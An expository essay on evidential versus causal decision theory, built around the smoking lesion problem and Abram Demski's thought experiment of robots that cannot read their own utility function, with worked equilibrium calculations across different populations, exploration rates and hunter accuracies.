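# Decision theory for agents uncertain about their own utility function

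## What does it mean for an agent not to know its own utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its acts. It describes the agent by its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In textbook problems, the agent usually knows this function. But an agent can act on a utility function without knowing which one it has. If agents with different utility functions tend to act differently, such an agent's choice is evidence about which one it has, and the leading theories of rational choice differ on how it should use that evidence.

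### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and at 20% if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

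The "if" in that calculation is ambiguous. It may express a conditional probability. The probability of a state s given an act a, written P(s|a), is P(s and a) divided by P(a), and is defined only when P(a) is above zero. Conditioning on the act treats it as evidence, since one looks only at the cases in which the act occurs and asks how often s holds among them. Alternatively, the "if" may express what would follow if an outside intervention set the act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(s|do(a)) for this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains that the operation fixes the act, recomputes whatever the act causally affects, and leaves everything else as it was.

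The two probabilities can differ because one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts the conditional probability into the average, and causal decision theory (CDT) the probability under intervention:

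EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

CDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s)

U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and the sum runs over all the states. An EDT agent picks the act that would be the best news, while a CDT agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Causal theorists have written their formula in several other ways, but these give the same recommendations in the cases that matter here. Both theories recommend the same act to the student if studying and passing go together only because studying helps. They can recommend different acts when some other factor influences both the act and the outcome.

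### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. The idea was wrong, but philosophers turned it into a thought experiment, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980). In the thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes some people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer. An agent who knows all this but cannot check whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke.

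The textbook chapter's version, which replaces the lesion with a gene, shows how the theories differ. The agent's utility is 0 if she abstains and does not get cancer. Smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. CDT uses the overall probability of cancer, which is 0.5 if half of all people smoke.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
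|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| CDT | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. The CDT result holds for any overall probability of cancer, not just 0.5, because intervening on smoking does not change that probability, so smoking always comes out ahead by exactly 1. The EDT result does not need a strong correlation if the agent values avoiding cancer enough more than smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer worth $1,000,000, so EDT recommends abstaining if smoking is associated with an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points in the probability of cancer.

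Most philosophers think that the agent should smoke. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) writes that this judgement is universal as far as he is aware, and that the abstainer gives up a pleasure and gets nothing for it. This has made the lesion a favourite argument for CDT, and a cleaner one than the older Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would decline a further thousand dollars. CDT agents take the thousand as well and usually find the closed box empty, which lets their critics ask why they are not rich. That question has less force against smokers, because their bad luck came from the lesion and not from a prediction of their choice.

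### Why the story is ill-posed

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objects that the smoking lesion story is inconsistent if the people in it are EDT agents. The story assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but EDT agents who hear the story are not inclined to smoke.

Suppose that everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics. Each person calculates an expected utility of −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so everyone abstains, with or without the lesion. The probability of smoking is then zero, which leaves P(cancer | smoke) undefined, and the calculation that led everyone to abstain can't be done. If a few people smoked by accident, at a rate independent of the lesion, smoking would be no evidence of cancer, and EDT would recommend it. If everyone instead followed CDT and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, and the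 correlation would again disappear.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same result formally. In his model of the lesion, an EDT or CDT agent's decision theory and picture of the world together determine what it does. If every agent follows one of these theories, the lesion has no effect on smoking, so the story needs some people who follow neither. The model could include such people, but an agent who calculates expected utilities needs her own probability of cancer, and statistics from people who smoke on impulse are a doubtful guide to it.

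Sjölander's result assumes that the lesion does not affect which decision theory a person follows, though he says his framework can drop this assumption. Neal explores what happens without it. He imagines a world in which everybody knows the facts and would like to smoke, and in which the lesion inclines people towards a way of deciding, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. The correlation remains. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT whom Neal quotes, had called such a lesion absurd, on the grounds that a lesion that causes smoking would also do so in people who have never heard of the problem, for whom CDT and EDT do not disagree. Neal answers that one can stipulate that everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells, another evidentialist, held that a common cause could not change a rational agent's decision rule. Neal replies that careful people have persisted in mistakes about decision theory for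 decades, whichever side is right. He admits that his story is rather implausible, but thinks it not much more so than the usual one. The greater difficulty, for present purposes, is that the correlation in his story depends on people following rival theories, which leaves open whether EDT goes wrong when all the agents follow it.

In the original story, the lesion affects the agent's desire to smoke, and an EDT agent's calculation takes desire into account. But an agent who can feel her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it (this reply is known as the tickle defence of EDT). For the story to work, the lesion must affect something that the decision theory uses as an input but that the agent is unaware of. The lesion can then influence what followers of the theory do, and the act still gives the agent new evidence that she has it.

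### An agent in two parts

Demski's remedy is to give this role to the utility function. His agents are robots that cannot read their own source code and have two modules. The epistemic module contains a probability distribution in an EDT robot, and a probability distribution together with causal beliefs in a CDT robot. It has no information about which utility function the robot has. The decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function and computes a value for each act by the EDT or the CDT formula. The epistemic module receives no information about this calculation, so the robot never notices that smoking got a high value. It can learn about its utility function only from its own acts.

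When an agent could have any of several utility functions, its type is the one it actually has. Demski's robots come in two types, smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers, and a hunter destroys every smoke-lover whether it smokes or not. Type plays the role of the lesion in the Smoking Lesion problem. It influences the robot's act through the decision module and separately leads to the robot's destruction. All the robots can follow the same decision theory and still have reason to act differently.

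A robot can calculate with a utility function without knowing what it is, because using a number does not require having a belief about it. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below its set point, but nothing in the device represents the fact that the set point is 20 degrees. In the formulas above, the utilities enter as multipliers. The probabilities are assigned to possible states of the world, which can differ in the robot's type. The robot can therefore multiply by the utilities of its actual type while being uncertain which type that is.

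Two robots, one of each type, can have the same beliefs, including a 50% probability of being a smoke-lover. They apply the same formula to the same probabilities but different utilities, so they may choose different acts. Each has consistent beliefs and is only unsure of a fact about itself, as a person can be unsure of her blood group. Because the types may choose differently, the act can be evidence of a robot's type, so P(smoke-lover | smoke) can be higher than 50%. An EDT robot takes this evidence into account before it acts, because its formula uses probabilities conditional on the act. For a CDT robot, P(smoke-lover | do(smoke)) stays at 50%, because smoking does not make a robot a smoke-lover.

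There is also a more traditional reason to think an agent can have a utility function without knowing it. Decision theorists often introduce utilities through representation theorems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, they fit some pair of a probability function and a utility function. If a utility function summarizes an agent's preferences, the agent can have one while holding false beliefs, or none, about those preferences. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein hold that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own probabilities, utilities and available acts, and they propose a "self-confident" decision theory that uses such facts even when the agent cannot ascertain them. Demski's robots are an extreme case, whereas people have at least some idea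 of what they like.

### Other ways of not knowing one's utilities

Philosophers have discussed other kinds of ignorance about utility, which are easy to confuse with the robots' kind. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul considers someone who has never eaten Vegemite. This person cannot know what eating it is like until they try it, so Paul argues that they do not know what utility the experience has for them and cannot use decision theory in the ordinary way to decide whether to try it.

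The essay *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* replies that this is uncertainty of a familiar kind. The person can leave the tastes out of account and assign probabilities directly to the possible utilities:

V(a) = Σᵤ u · P(the utility of a is u)

If she thinks her utility for eating Vegemite is equally likely to be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, the expected value of eating it is −18, and she should decline if declining is worth 0. The essay concedes that it is fair to ask where these probabilities should come from, but the same question arises wherever evidence is scarce.

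Whether or not this answers Paul, it does not describe the robots. The Vegemite novice averages over everything her utility might be, so her choice depends only on her beliefs. If the robots did likewise, a smoke-lover and a non-smoke-lover with the same beliefs would give smoking the same value, and smoking would reveal nothing about which of them had done it. In Demski's design the robot's actual utility function does the multiplying, even though its beliefs leave open which function that is. (Paul's other well-known example, becoming a parent, concerns an experience that may change a person's utility function. That can trouble someone who knows both the old function and the new one.)

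A person may also be unsure which values are correct. Someone who wonders whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering may know what she currently prefers but doubt whether she ought to prefer it. She would look to argument and reflection for an answer, since observing her own choices would tell her little. The robot in Demski's example is uncertain about a fact rather than about what it should want. It does not know which utility function its decision module is using.

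Demski calls this "simply a bad agent design" and says he would have preferred an example that didn't depend on one. But he thinks the design is not unrealistic as an extrapolation of AI systems in 2017, when he was writing, and not a particularly bad model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values.

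## What do evidential and causal decision theory tell the robots to do?

Demski's case needs only a few numbers. Half of the robots are smoke-lovers and half are non-smoke-lovers. Smoking adds 10 to a smoke-lover's utility. It subtracts 1 from a non-smoke-lover's, because something to smoke costs money and a non-smoke-lover gets nothing out of it. Robots of both types assign −100 to their own destruction. The hunter works from a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers. The robots have no access to it, so their own serial numbers tell them nothing. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives these payoffs:

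| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and spares every non-smoke-lover. Each robot must still consider them, because it knows all of this except its own type and so has to allow for both destruction and survival. A smoke-lover's decision module uses the first two rows, and a non-smoke-lover's uses the last two. Whether it makes sense to combine one type's utilities with uncertainty about type is disputed, but Demski's robots do this.

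### CDT robots follow their tastes

Before it acts, a robot puts its probability of destruction at 50%, the same as its probability of being a smoke-lover. A CDT robot uses that figure for both acts. For a smoke-lover:

V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

With any other probability of destruction, both values would change, but smoking would still be worth 10 more than abstaining. A non-smoke-lover gets −51 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it abstains.

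The behaviour of CDT robots therefore reveals their type. A robot that smokes can work out that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter will destroy it. It could foresee this before acting, but the inference has no weight in the CDT formula, because the robot's action doesn't change whether it is on the list.

### EDT robots mostly abstain

An EDT robot uses a different probability of destruction for each act. For a smoke-lover:

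V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smoke)

V(abstain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain)

Smoking has the higher expected value if P(smoke-lover | smoke) exceeds P(smoke-lover | abstain) by less than 0.1. At a difference of exactly 0.1, the extra probability of destruction lowers the expected value of smoking by 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is as much as smoking adds.

The story does not include the size of the gap. The gap depends on how often each type of robot smokes, and how often smoke-lovers smoke depends on the gap. So we have to find an equilibrium, a set of smoking frequencies that neither type wants to change, given the beliefs those frequencies support.

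Demski assumes that the robots occasionally explore, meaning that they act at random regardless of what they have calculated. The exploration rate ε is the probability that a robot smokes when its calculation favours abstaining. The example here assumes that a robot is equally likely to abstain when its calculation favours smoking, that ε is 1%, and that there are 1,000 robots of each type.

Suppose first that no smoke-lover smokes by choice. Ten robots of each type still smoke because they are exploring, so half of all smokers are smoke-lovers, the same proportion as among abstainers. The gap is therefore zero, and smoking is no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover then values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so every smoke-lover wants to smoke.

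Suppose instead that all smoke-lovers choose to smoke. Then 990 of them smoke, along with 10 exploring non-smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers make up 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers. A smoke-lover values smoking at −89 and abstaining at −1, so every smoke-lover now wants to abstain.

The equilibrium lies between these two patterns, and much closer to the first:

| Smoke-lovers who smoke | P(smoke-lover given smoke) | P(smoke-lover given abstain) | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
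|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −40.0 | −50.0 |
| 1.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 | −50.0 | −49.9 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.50 | −56.7 | −49.7 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.48 | −80.9 | −47.6 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | −89.0 | −1.0 |

To derive it, let non-smoke-lovers smoke at the rate ε and smoke-lovers at k times that rate. The types are equally numerous, so the proportion of smoke-lovers among smokers is kε / (kε + ε), or k / (k + 1). If ε is small, nearly all robots abstain, and the proportion among abstainers is close to 0.5. A smoke-lover is indifferent when

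k / (k + 1) − 0.5 = 0.1

which gives k = 1.5. Smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the exploration rate, or 1.5% of the time when ε is 1%. (The exact figure is 1.49%, because the proportion among abstainers is slightly below 0.5.) Out of the 2,000 robots, about 15 smoke-lovers and 10 non-smoke-lovers smoke. If ε were 0.1%, smoke-lovers would smoke only 0.15% of the time. The multiple of 1.5 is specific to a population with equal numbers of each type.

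There is no other equilibrium. A non-smoke-lover would choose to smoke only if smokers were less likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers, by more than one percentage point. That would require smoke-lovers to smoke less often than non-smoke-lovers. But smoking would then be good news, which would give smoke-lovers a second reason to smoke, on top of the 10 units. They would all choose to smoke, and no group can smoke more often than that, so the requirement cannot be met. Non-smoke-lovers therefore smoke only when exploring, at rate ε. With that rate fixed, the gap between smokers' and abstainers' probabilities of being smoke-lovers widens as smoke-lovers smoke more often, so it equals 0.1 at exactly one value of their smoking rate. Below that value all smoke-lovers want to smoke, and above it none do.

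### How identical robots come to act differently

About 10 of the 15 smoke-lovers who smoke are exploring. The other 5 choose to smoke, while 995 smoke-lovers with the same beliefs and utility function choose not to. The robots could not split this way if they always took the act with the higher value.

Demski suggests imagining a very small amount of noise in the robots' calculations. Near the equilibrium, both acts are worth about −50 to a smoke-lover, so a tiny error can change the choice. If the errors in the comparison follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, smoke-lovers settle at a smoking rate of about 1.51%. At that rate, smoking is worth a quarter of a unit less than abstaining, and only about one smoke-lover in 200 makes an error large enough to make smoking look better. If fewer of them smoked, smoking would be weaker evidence of being a smoke-lover,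 so smaller errors would be enough and the rate would rise again. Non-smoke-lovers would need an error of more than 11 units to choose smoking, so noise on this scale makes no difference to them.

How a population would arrive at these frequencies depends on what information the robots use. If each generation of robots relied only on the statistics of the one before, smoke-lovers would swing between nearly all smoking and nearly all abstaining. A long cumulative record would dampen the swings, and robots that understood the whole situation could calculate the equilibrium in advance.

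### Why the robots have to explore

Suppose ε is zero. If any smoke-lovers smoked, they would be the only smokers, so P(smoke-lover | smoke) would be 1 and the gap would be at least 0.5. They would all prefer to stop. That leaves only the case where nobody smokes, in which P(smoke-lover | smoke) is undefined, as P(cancer | smoke) was in the original story. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this as a general problem for agents that know their own behaviour and evaluate acts by conditioning on them. Formal treatments of EDT often exclude it by assumption. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), for example, keeps the predictor's error rate in Newcomb's problem strictly above zero so that every act has nonzero probability.

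One could stipulate a value for the missing probability, P(smoke-lover | smoke). Half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, so any value above 0.6 stops smoke-lovers from smoking. The robots could believe that 61% of smokers would be smoke-lovers or that all of them would, and they would never see evidence against either belief because nobody smokes. "Nobody smokes" is then stable, but it depends on an arbitrary belief. With exploration, some robots do smoke, and the robots' beliefs have to match the actual share of smoke-lovers among smokers. As ε shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium value of P(smoke-lover | smoke) stays at about 0.6.

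Economists face the same difficulty in signalling games, where a sender who knows its own type chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal forms a belief about the type and responds. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, explain that these games typically have many equilibria because Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after a signal that no type sends in equilibrium. In their model, inexperienced senders occasionally try such signals to learn how receivers will respond, and types with more to gain from a given experiment try it more often. Their companion paper, *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017), uses these differences to restrict what receivers can believe about the sender of an unusual signal.

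Demski's robots, by contrast, explore at the same rate whatever their type, and his result depends on this. If smoke-lovers explored smoking at least 1.5 times as often as non-smoke-lovers, exploration alone would bring the proportion of smoke-lovers among smokers to 60% or more, and no smoke-lover would smoke by choice.

The exploration must also be unpredictable to the robot. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that knew when it was not exploring could treat its ordinary choices as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. This would undo the robots' equilibrium. Of the 25 smokers in the example, 20 are exploring, 10 of each type, and the 5 who choose to smoke are all smoke-lovers. A robot that knew it was choosing would compare itself with those 5 alone and conclude that if it smoked, it was certainly a smoke-lover. It and every other smoke-lover would therefore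 abstain, and the probability conditional on *choosing* to smoke would again be undefined.

Some sources of randomness can mislead EDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an agent that will take the best available act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Taking that act would be evidence of damage, so EDT may reject it even though the act does no harm. The conditional probability is well defined, but it reflects what might make the agent act that way, which is irrelevant to the act's merits. Soares and Fallenstein call induced uncertainty a partial and unsatisfactory remedy. Demski's version avoids this problem because exploration is independent of both type and damage.

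### What the EDT robots give up

The hunter destroys the same 1,000 smoke-lovers whichever theory the robots follow. Under CDT, 990 of them smoke first, for a total of 9,900 units of enjoyment. Under EDT, about 15 do, for a total of 150. The average smoke-lover gets about −90.1 under CDT and −99.85 under EDT, so smoke-lovers under EDT forgo nearly all of the 10 units each could have had. Non-smoke-lovers do equally well under both theories, so they gain nothing from the smoke-lovers' restraint.

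Even as news, abstaining is worth little to an EDT robot, since it lowers the robot's probability of being a smoke-lover only from 50% to 49.9%. Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, so their probabilities, if accurate, must average 50% across smokers and abstainers. Abstaining could therefore be better news only if smoking were worse news or more common.

Comparing this with a signalling game helps explain where EDT goes wrong. In such a game, a sender often has good reason to hide its type, because the receiver will respond to what it infers. EDT smoke-lovers also avoid an act that would reveal their type, but the act would reveal it only to their own epistemic module, because the hunter already has the list and ignores smoking.

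*Smoking Lesion Steelman* counts this result as a mistake by EDT because smoking does not increase a robot's chance of destruction, and CDT smoke-lovers smoke. EDT itself would recommend smoking to a smoke-lover that learned its type, since the robot would then compare −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining. If the robot wrongly believed it was a non-smoke-lover, its decision module would still use a smoke-lover's utilities and would compare +10 with 0. The robot would therefore smoke if it were certain of either type, yet it usually abstains while it is unsure.

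Demski uses the case to support a more general hypothesis. An ideal agent could condition on every input to its decision, including its utility function. Once it knew its type, its act would carry no further information about whether the hunter was coming, so EDT and CDT would agree. Under EDT, an agent that cannot observe one of these inputs may mistake its act for a sign of danger. On this view, CDT corrects the error by ignoring the connection between act and danger, which full knowledge would have made irrelevant.

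Smoke-lovers who smoke end up 10 units better off than smoke-lovers who abstain. A defender of EDT might point out that abstainers do better on average, with −49.9 against −54.4 for smokers in the equilibrium above, but this is only because a larger proportion of smokers are smoke-lovers. Followers of CDT also do better than followers of EDT, since the hunter, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, treats both populations alike.

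The general complaint against EDT is that it recommends what David Lewis called "managing the news", choosing an act because it would be a good sign rather than because it would do any good. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with higher stakes. An AI that trades shares stands to lose $150 million if there is a scandal at a company it has invested in. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the AI will do. He demands $100 million from the AI if either there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both. When the demand arrives, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal, and that losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

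Demski had thought that a case of this kind, known as XOR blackmail, was the main effective argument against EDT. But an EDT agent that chooses its policy before any demand arrives will refuse to pay, so the case does not show that anyone needs CDT. He presents the smoking robots as a harder case because he thinks choosing a policy in advance would not help them.

It is less clear how much the verdict on the robots proves. The 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that a strong intuition about what to do in a case is not itself a reason to do it. Its author shares the common intuition that one should smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem, and traces it to the principle that deciding is not about managing the news. But the author also thinks one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of oneself, which looks like managing the news too, since cooperating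 does not cause the copy to cooperate. The essay concludes that one has to judge the principle on its own merits, and that someone who finds the independent case for EDT strong enough might end up accepting news management. By this standard, the EDT robots' lost enjoyment counts against EDT only if there is good reason to evaluate acts by their effects.

Demski is cautious for a different reason. He thinks it quite plausible that his conclusion depends on the details of how the robots are ignorant of their utility functions. If so, the remedy might be building agents that aren't ignorant in that way, rather than adopting CDT.

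## How does the answer depend on the population?

In Demski's story, half of the robots are smoke-lovers, and EDT leads almost every smoke-lover to abstain. In some other populations about half of the smoke-lovers smoke, and in others nearly all do. A reader's comment under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* works out the equilibrium for any fraction n of robots that are smoke-lovers, keeping the rest of the story the same.

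### The equilibrium for any share of smoke-lovers

Let smoke-lovers smoke with probability p and non-smoke-lovers with probability q. By Bayes' theorem,

P(smoke-lover | smoke) = pn / (pn + q(1 − n))

P(smoke-lover | abstain) = (1 − p)n / (1 − pn − q(1 − n))

As before, a smoke-lover is indifferent when the first probability exceeds the second by 0.1. Non-smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, so q = ε.

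Suppose first that smoke-lovers smoke at a small multiple of the exploration rate, p = kε. The ε then cancels out of the first formula. If ε is small, nearly all robots abstain and the second probability is close to n. The condition for indifference becomes

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

and its solution is

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

At n = 0.5, this gives 1.5, as in the original story. As n approaches 0.9, the denominator approaches zero and k grows without limit. Beyond 0.9, there is no solution of this kind, because the right-hand side of the condition is a probability and would have to exceed 1.

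Above 90%, smoke-lovers smoke at a rate that stays sizeable however small ε becomes. Exploring non-smoke-lovers are then a negligible part of all smokers, so P(smoke-lover | smoke) is practically 1, and P(smoke-lover | abstain) has to be 0.9:

(1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.9

which gives p = 10 − 9/n. The commenter also wrote a short Python simulation, and it agreed with the algebra on both sides of 90%.

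The table shows four populations when exploration is very rare. Its last column shows how much less enjoyment robots get under EDT than under CDT, averaged over all robots of both types.

| Share of smoke-lovers (n) | How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover given smoke) | P(smoke-lover given abstain) | Average loss per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 × ε | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 × ε | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
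| 0.80 | 2.25 × ε | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.5 |

The multiple is the same at 10% and 80% because k is a ratio of odds. In a population with 10% smoke-lovers, the odds that a robot is a smoke-lover are 1 to 9, and in equilibrium the odds for a robot that smokes are 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. With 80%, the odds also increase by a factor of 2.25, from 4 to 1 for any robot to 9 to 1 for one that smokes.

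Non-smoke-lovers never want to smoke. Below 90%, smoking is rare enough that they would choose it only if k were less than 1 − 1/(101n − 100n²). Smoke-lovers would then smoke less often than non-smoke-lovers, which would make smoking good news. But k is always above 1 in equilibrium. Above 90%, smoking is again bad news, so non-smoke-lovers have two reasons to abstain.

The formulas are limits for small ε, and with a realistic exploration rate the change at 90% is gradual. If ε is 1% and exactly 90% of robots are smoke-lovers, the smoke-lovers smoke 11% of the time. There is also an exception when smoke-lovers are very rare. With the same ε, if only one robot in 1,000 is a smoke-lover and all smoke-lovers smoke, they make up just 9% of smokers, because non-smoke-lovers who smoke while exploring outnumber them ten to one. Smoking then lowers a smoke-lover's expected utility by 9 units through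 the bad news and raises it by 10 through enjoyment, so every smoke-lover smokes. The exception applies to a smaller range of populations as exploration becomes rarer.

### Why the threshold is at 90%

In a population with 95% smoke-lovers, a robot that has not yet acted already puts its probability of destruction at 95%. At worst, it would learn from smoking that it is certainly a smoke-lover, which would raise that probability by 5 percentage points. That increase is equivalent to losing 5 units, and smoking is worth 10, so every smoke-lover would choose to smoke if smoking remained rare.

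Smoke-lovers don't all smoke because abstaining becomes better news as more of them smoke. For example, a population of 2,000 robots might include 1,900 smoke-lovers. If 1,000 of them smoke and we ignore exploration, the abstainers are the other 900 smoke-lovers and the 100 non-smoke-lovers. An abstainer then has a 10% chance of surviving and a smoker has none, so the two acts have the same expected utility. If all 1,900 smoked, every abstainer would be safe, and smoke-lovers would want to abstain. The act carries no news only when every robot is a smoke-lover, and then they all smoke.

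The same reasoning covers other payoffs. Let b be the benefit of smoking to a smoke-lover and d the loss from being destroyed. The smoke-lover is indifferent when the gap between the two probabilities is b/d, and the threshold share is 1 − b/d. Writing r for b/d, the two formulas become

k = 1 + r / (n(1 − r − n)) below the threshold

p = (1 − (1 − n)/r) / n above it

If smoking were worth 50 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%. If it were worth 1 unit, the threshold would be 99%, and in a population with equal numbers, smoke-lovers would smoke only 4% more often than robots that smoke by accident. When b is at least as large as d, EDT smoke-lovers always smoke, because no news can outweigh the benefit.

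The utility that non-smoke-lovers lose by smoking does not appear in these formulas, but it has to be above zero. If they lost nothing, there would be a second equilibrium in which everybody smokes. In that equilibrium, smoking would not be evidence of type, and non-smoke-lovers would have no reason to stop.

The robots' case against EDT does not require equal numbers, but the size of the loss varies with the share of smoke-lovers. The average loss per robot is largest at the threshold, at 9 units, and falls to zero as the share of smoke-lovers approaches 100%.

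### Unequal exploration

Neither Demski nor the commenter varies the other assumptions, but the same formulas show what would happen. The equilibrium fixes how often smoke-lovers smoke in total, whether through exploration or by choice, so the more they explore, the less they choose to smoke. If smoke-lovers explore half as often as the others, they choose to smoke more often. If the two groups are equal in size, smoke-lovers stop choosing to smoke once they explore 1.5 times as often as the others.

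The critical ratio is k, so it is 2.25 whether smoke-lovers are 10% or 80% of the population. Above 90% there is no critical ratio, because even if all exploring smokers were smoke-lovers, the news would not be bad enough to deter the rest from smoking, as long as exploration is rare.

### An imperfect hunter

A hunter with a faulty list would sometimes miss smoke-lovers and sometimes destroy other robots. Let δ be the difference between the two types' probabilities of destruction. A robot that learns it is a smoke-lover now has to add only δ to its probability of destruction, where before it added 1. The formulas still hold if b/d is replaced everywhere with b/(dδ). For equal numbers of each type and Demski's payoffs, the results are:

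| Difference in destruction rates (δ) | How often smoke-lovers smoke | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × ε | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 × ε | 80% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.12 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.10 or less | always, unless exploring | none |

When δ is no more than b/d (0.1 here), smoke-lovers smoke freely in every population, because even certainty about their type would lower their expected utility by no more than smoking raises it. EDT and CDT then recommend the same acts. For example, a hunter who destroys 55% of smoke-lovers and 45% of the others would not change the robots' behaviour, although smoking would still be evidence of danger.

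If the hunter targets non-smoke-lovers instead, EDT errs in the opposite direction. Smoke-lovers now abstain only when exploring, so smoking is evidence that a robot is safe, and a non-smoke-lover loses only 1 unit by smoking. With equal numbers of each type, non-smoke-lovers abstain just 1.04 times as often as smoke-lovers in equilibrium. At an exploration rate of 1%, about 99% of non-smoke-lovers smoke, losing 1 unit each, and the hunter still destroys all of them. So EDT favours whichever act is more common among safe robots, and has no general bias towards abstaining.

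### A few CDT robots

So far all the robots have followed the same theory, but a few CDT robots are enough to change what the EDT robots do. Suppose there are 1,000 robots of each type, the exploration rate is 1%, and the robots estimate their danger from the behaviour of the whole population. If all of them follow EDT, about 5 smoke-lovers smoke by choice. If 10 of the 2,000 robots follow CDT, 5 of each type, the 5 CDT smoke-lovers smoke. That is already about as many as would smoke by choice in the all-EDT population, so no EDT smoke-lover chooses to smoke. The same is true whenever at least 0.5% of the robots follow CDT.

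The equilibrium also becomes more robust. If 5% of robots follow CDT, smoke-lovers make up 86% of smokers. An EDT smoke-lover then values smoking at about −76 and abstaining at about −49, so small errors in its calculation no longer change what it does. Fewer CDT robots are needed when exploration is rarer. At an exploration rate of 0.1%, 0.05% of the population is enough.

Above the threshold, a small minority has less influence. When 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of all robots would have to follow CDT before EDT smoke-lovers gave up smoking by choice.

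Robots that act at random have the opposite effect. Their type doesn't affect whether they smoke, so they make smoking weaker evidence of a robot's type. But for smoke-lovers to always smoke, the exploration rate (the share of robots acting at random) would have to be at least 45%, assuming the types are equally common and all other robots follow EDT.

### Which robots should a robot compare itself with?

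The effect of the CDT minority depends on whether EDT robots count CDT robots as evidence. An EDT robot that knows it follows EDT could leave the CDT robots out of its statistics, and smoke-lovers would then go back to smoking 1.5 times as often as the exploration rate. The choice matters more in a population with 95% smoke-lovers, of which 30% follow CDT. There, EDT smoke-lovers smoke 53% of the time if they count only EDT robots and 32% if they count everyone.

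In statistics, a reference class is the group from which one takes a frequency. People on internet forums have long argued about which reference class an EDT agent should use, and whether EDT's apparent mistakes come from the theory or from a bad choice of class.

In that argument's sunscreen example, 10% of people burn easily, and 90% of them wear sunscreen, compared with 10% of everybody else. Half of those who wear it therefore burn easily, compared with about 1% of those who don't. A woman who doesn't know whether she burns easily might reason that it is better to be a typical non-wearer than a typical wearer, and so go without sunscreen, even though it would protect her either way.

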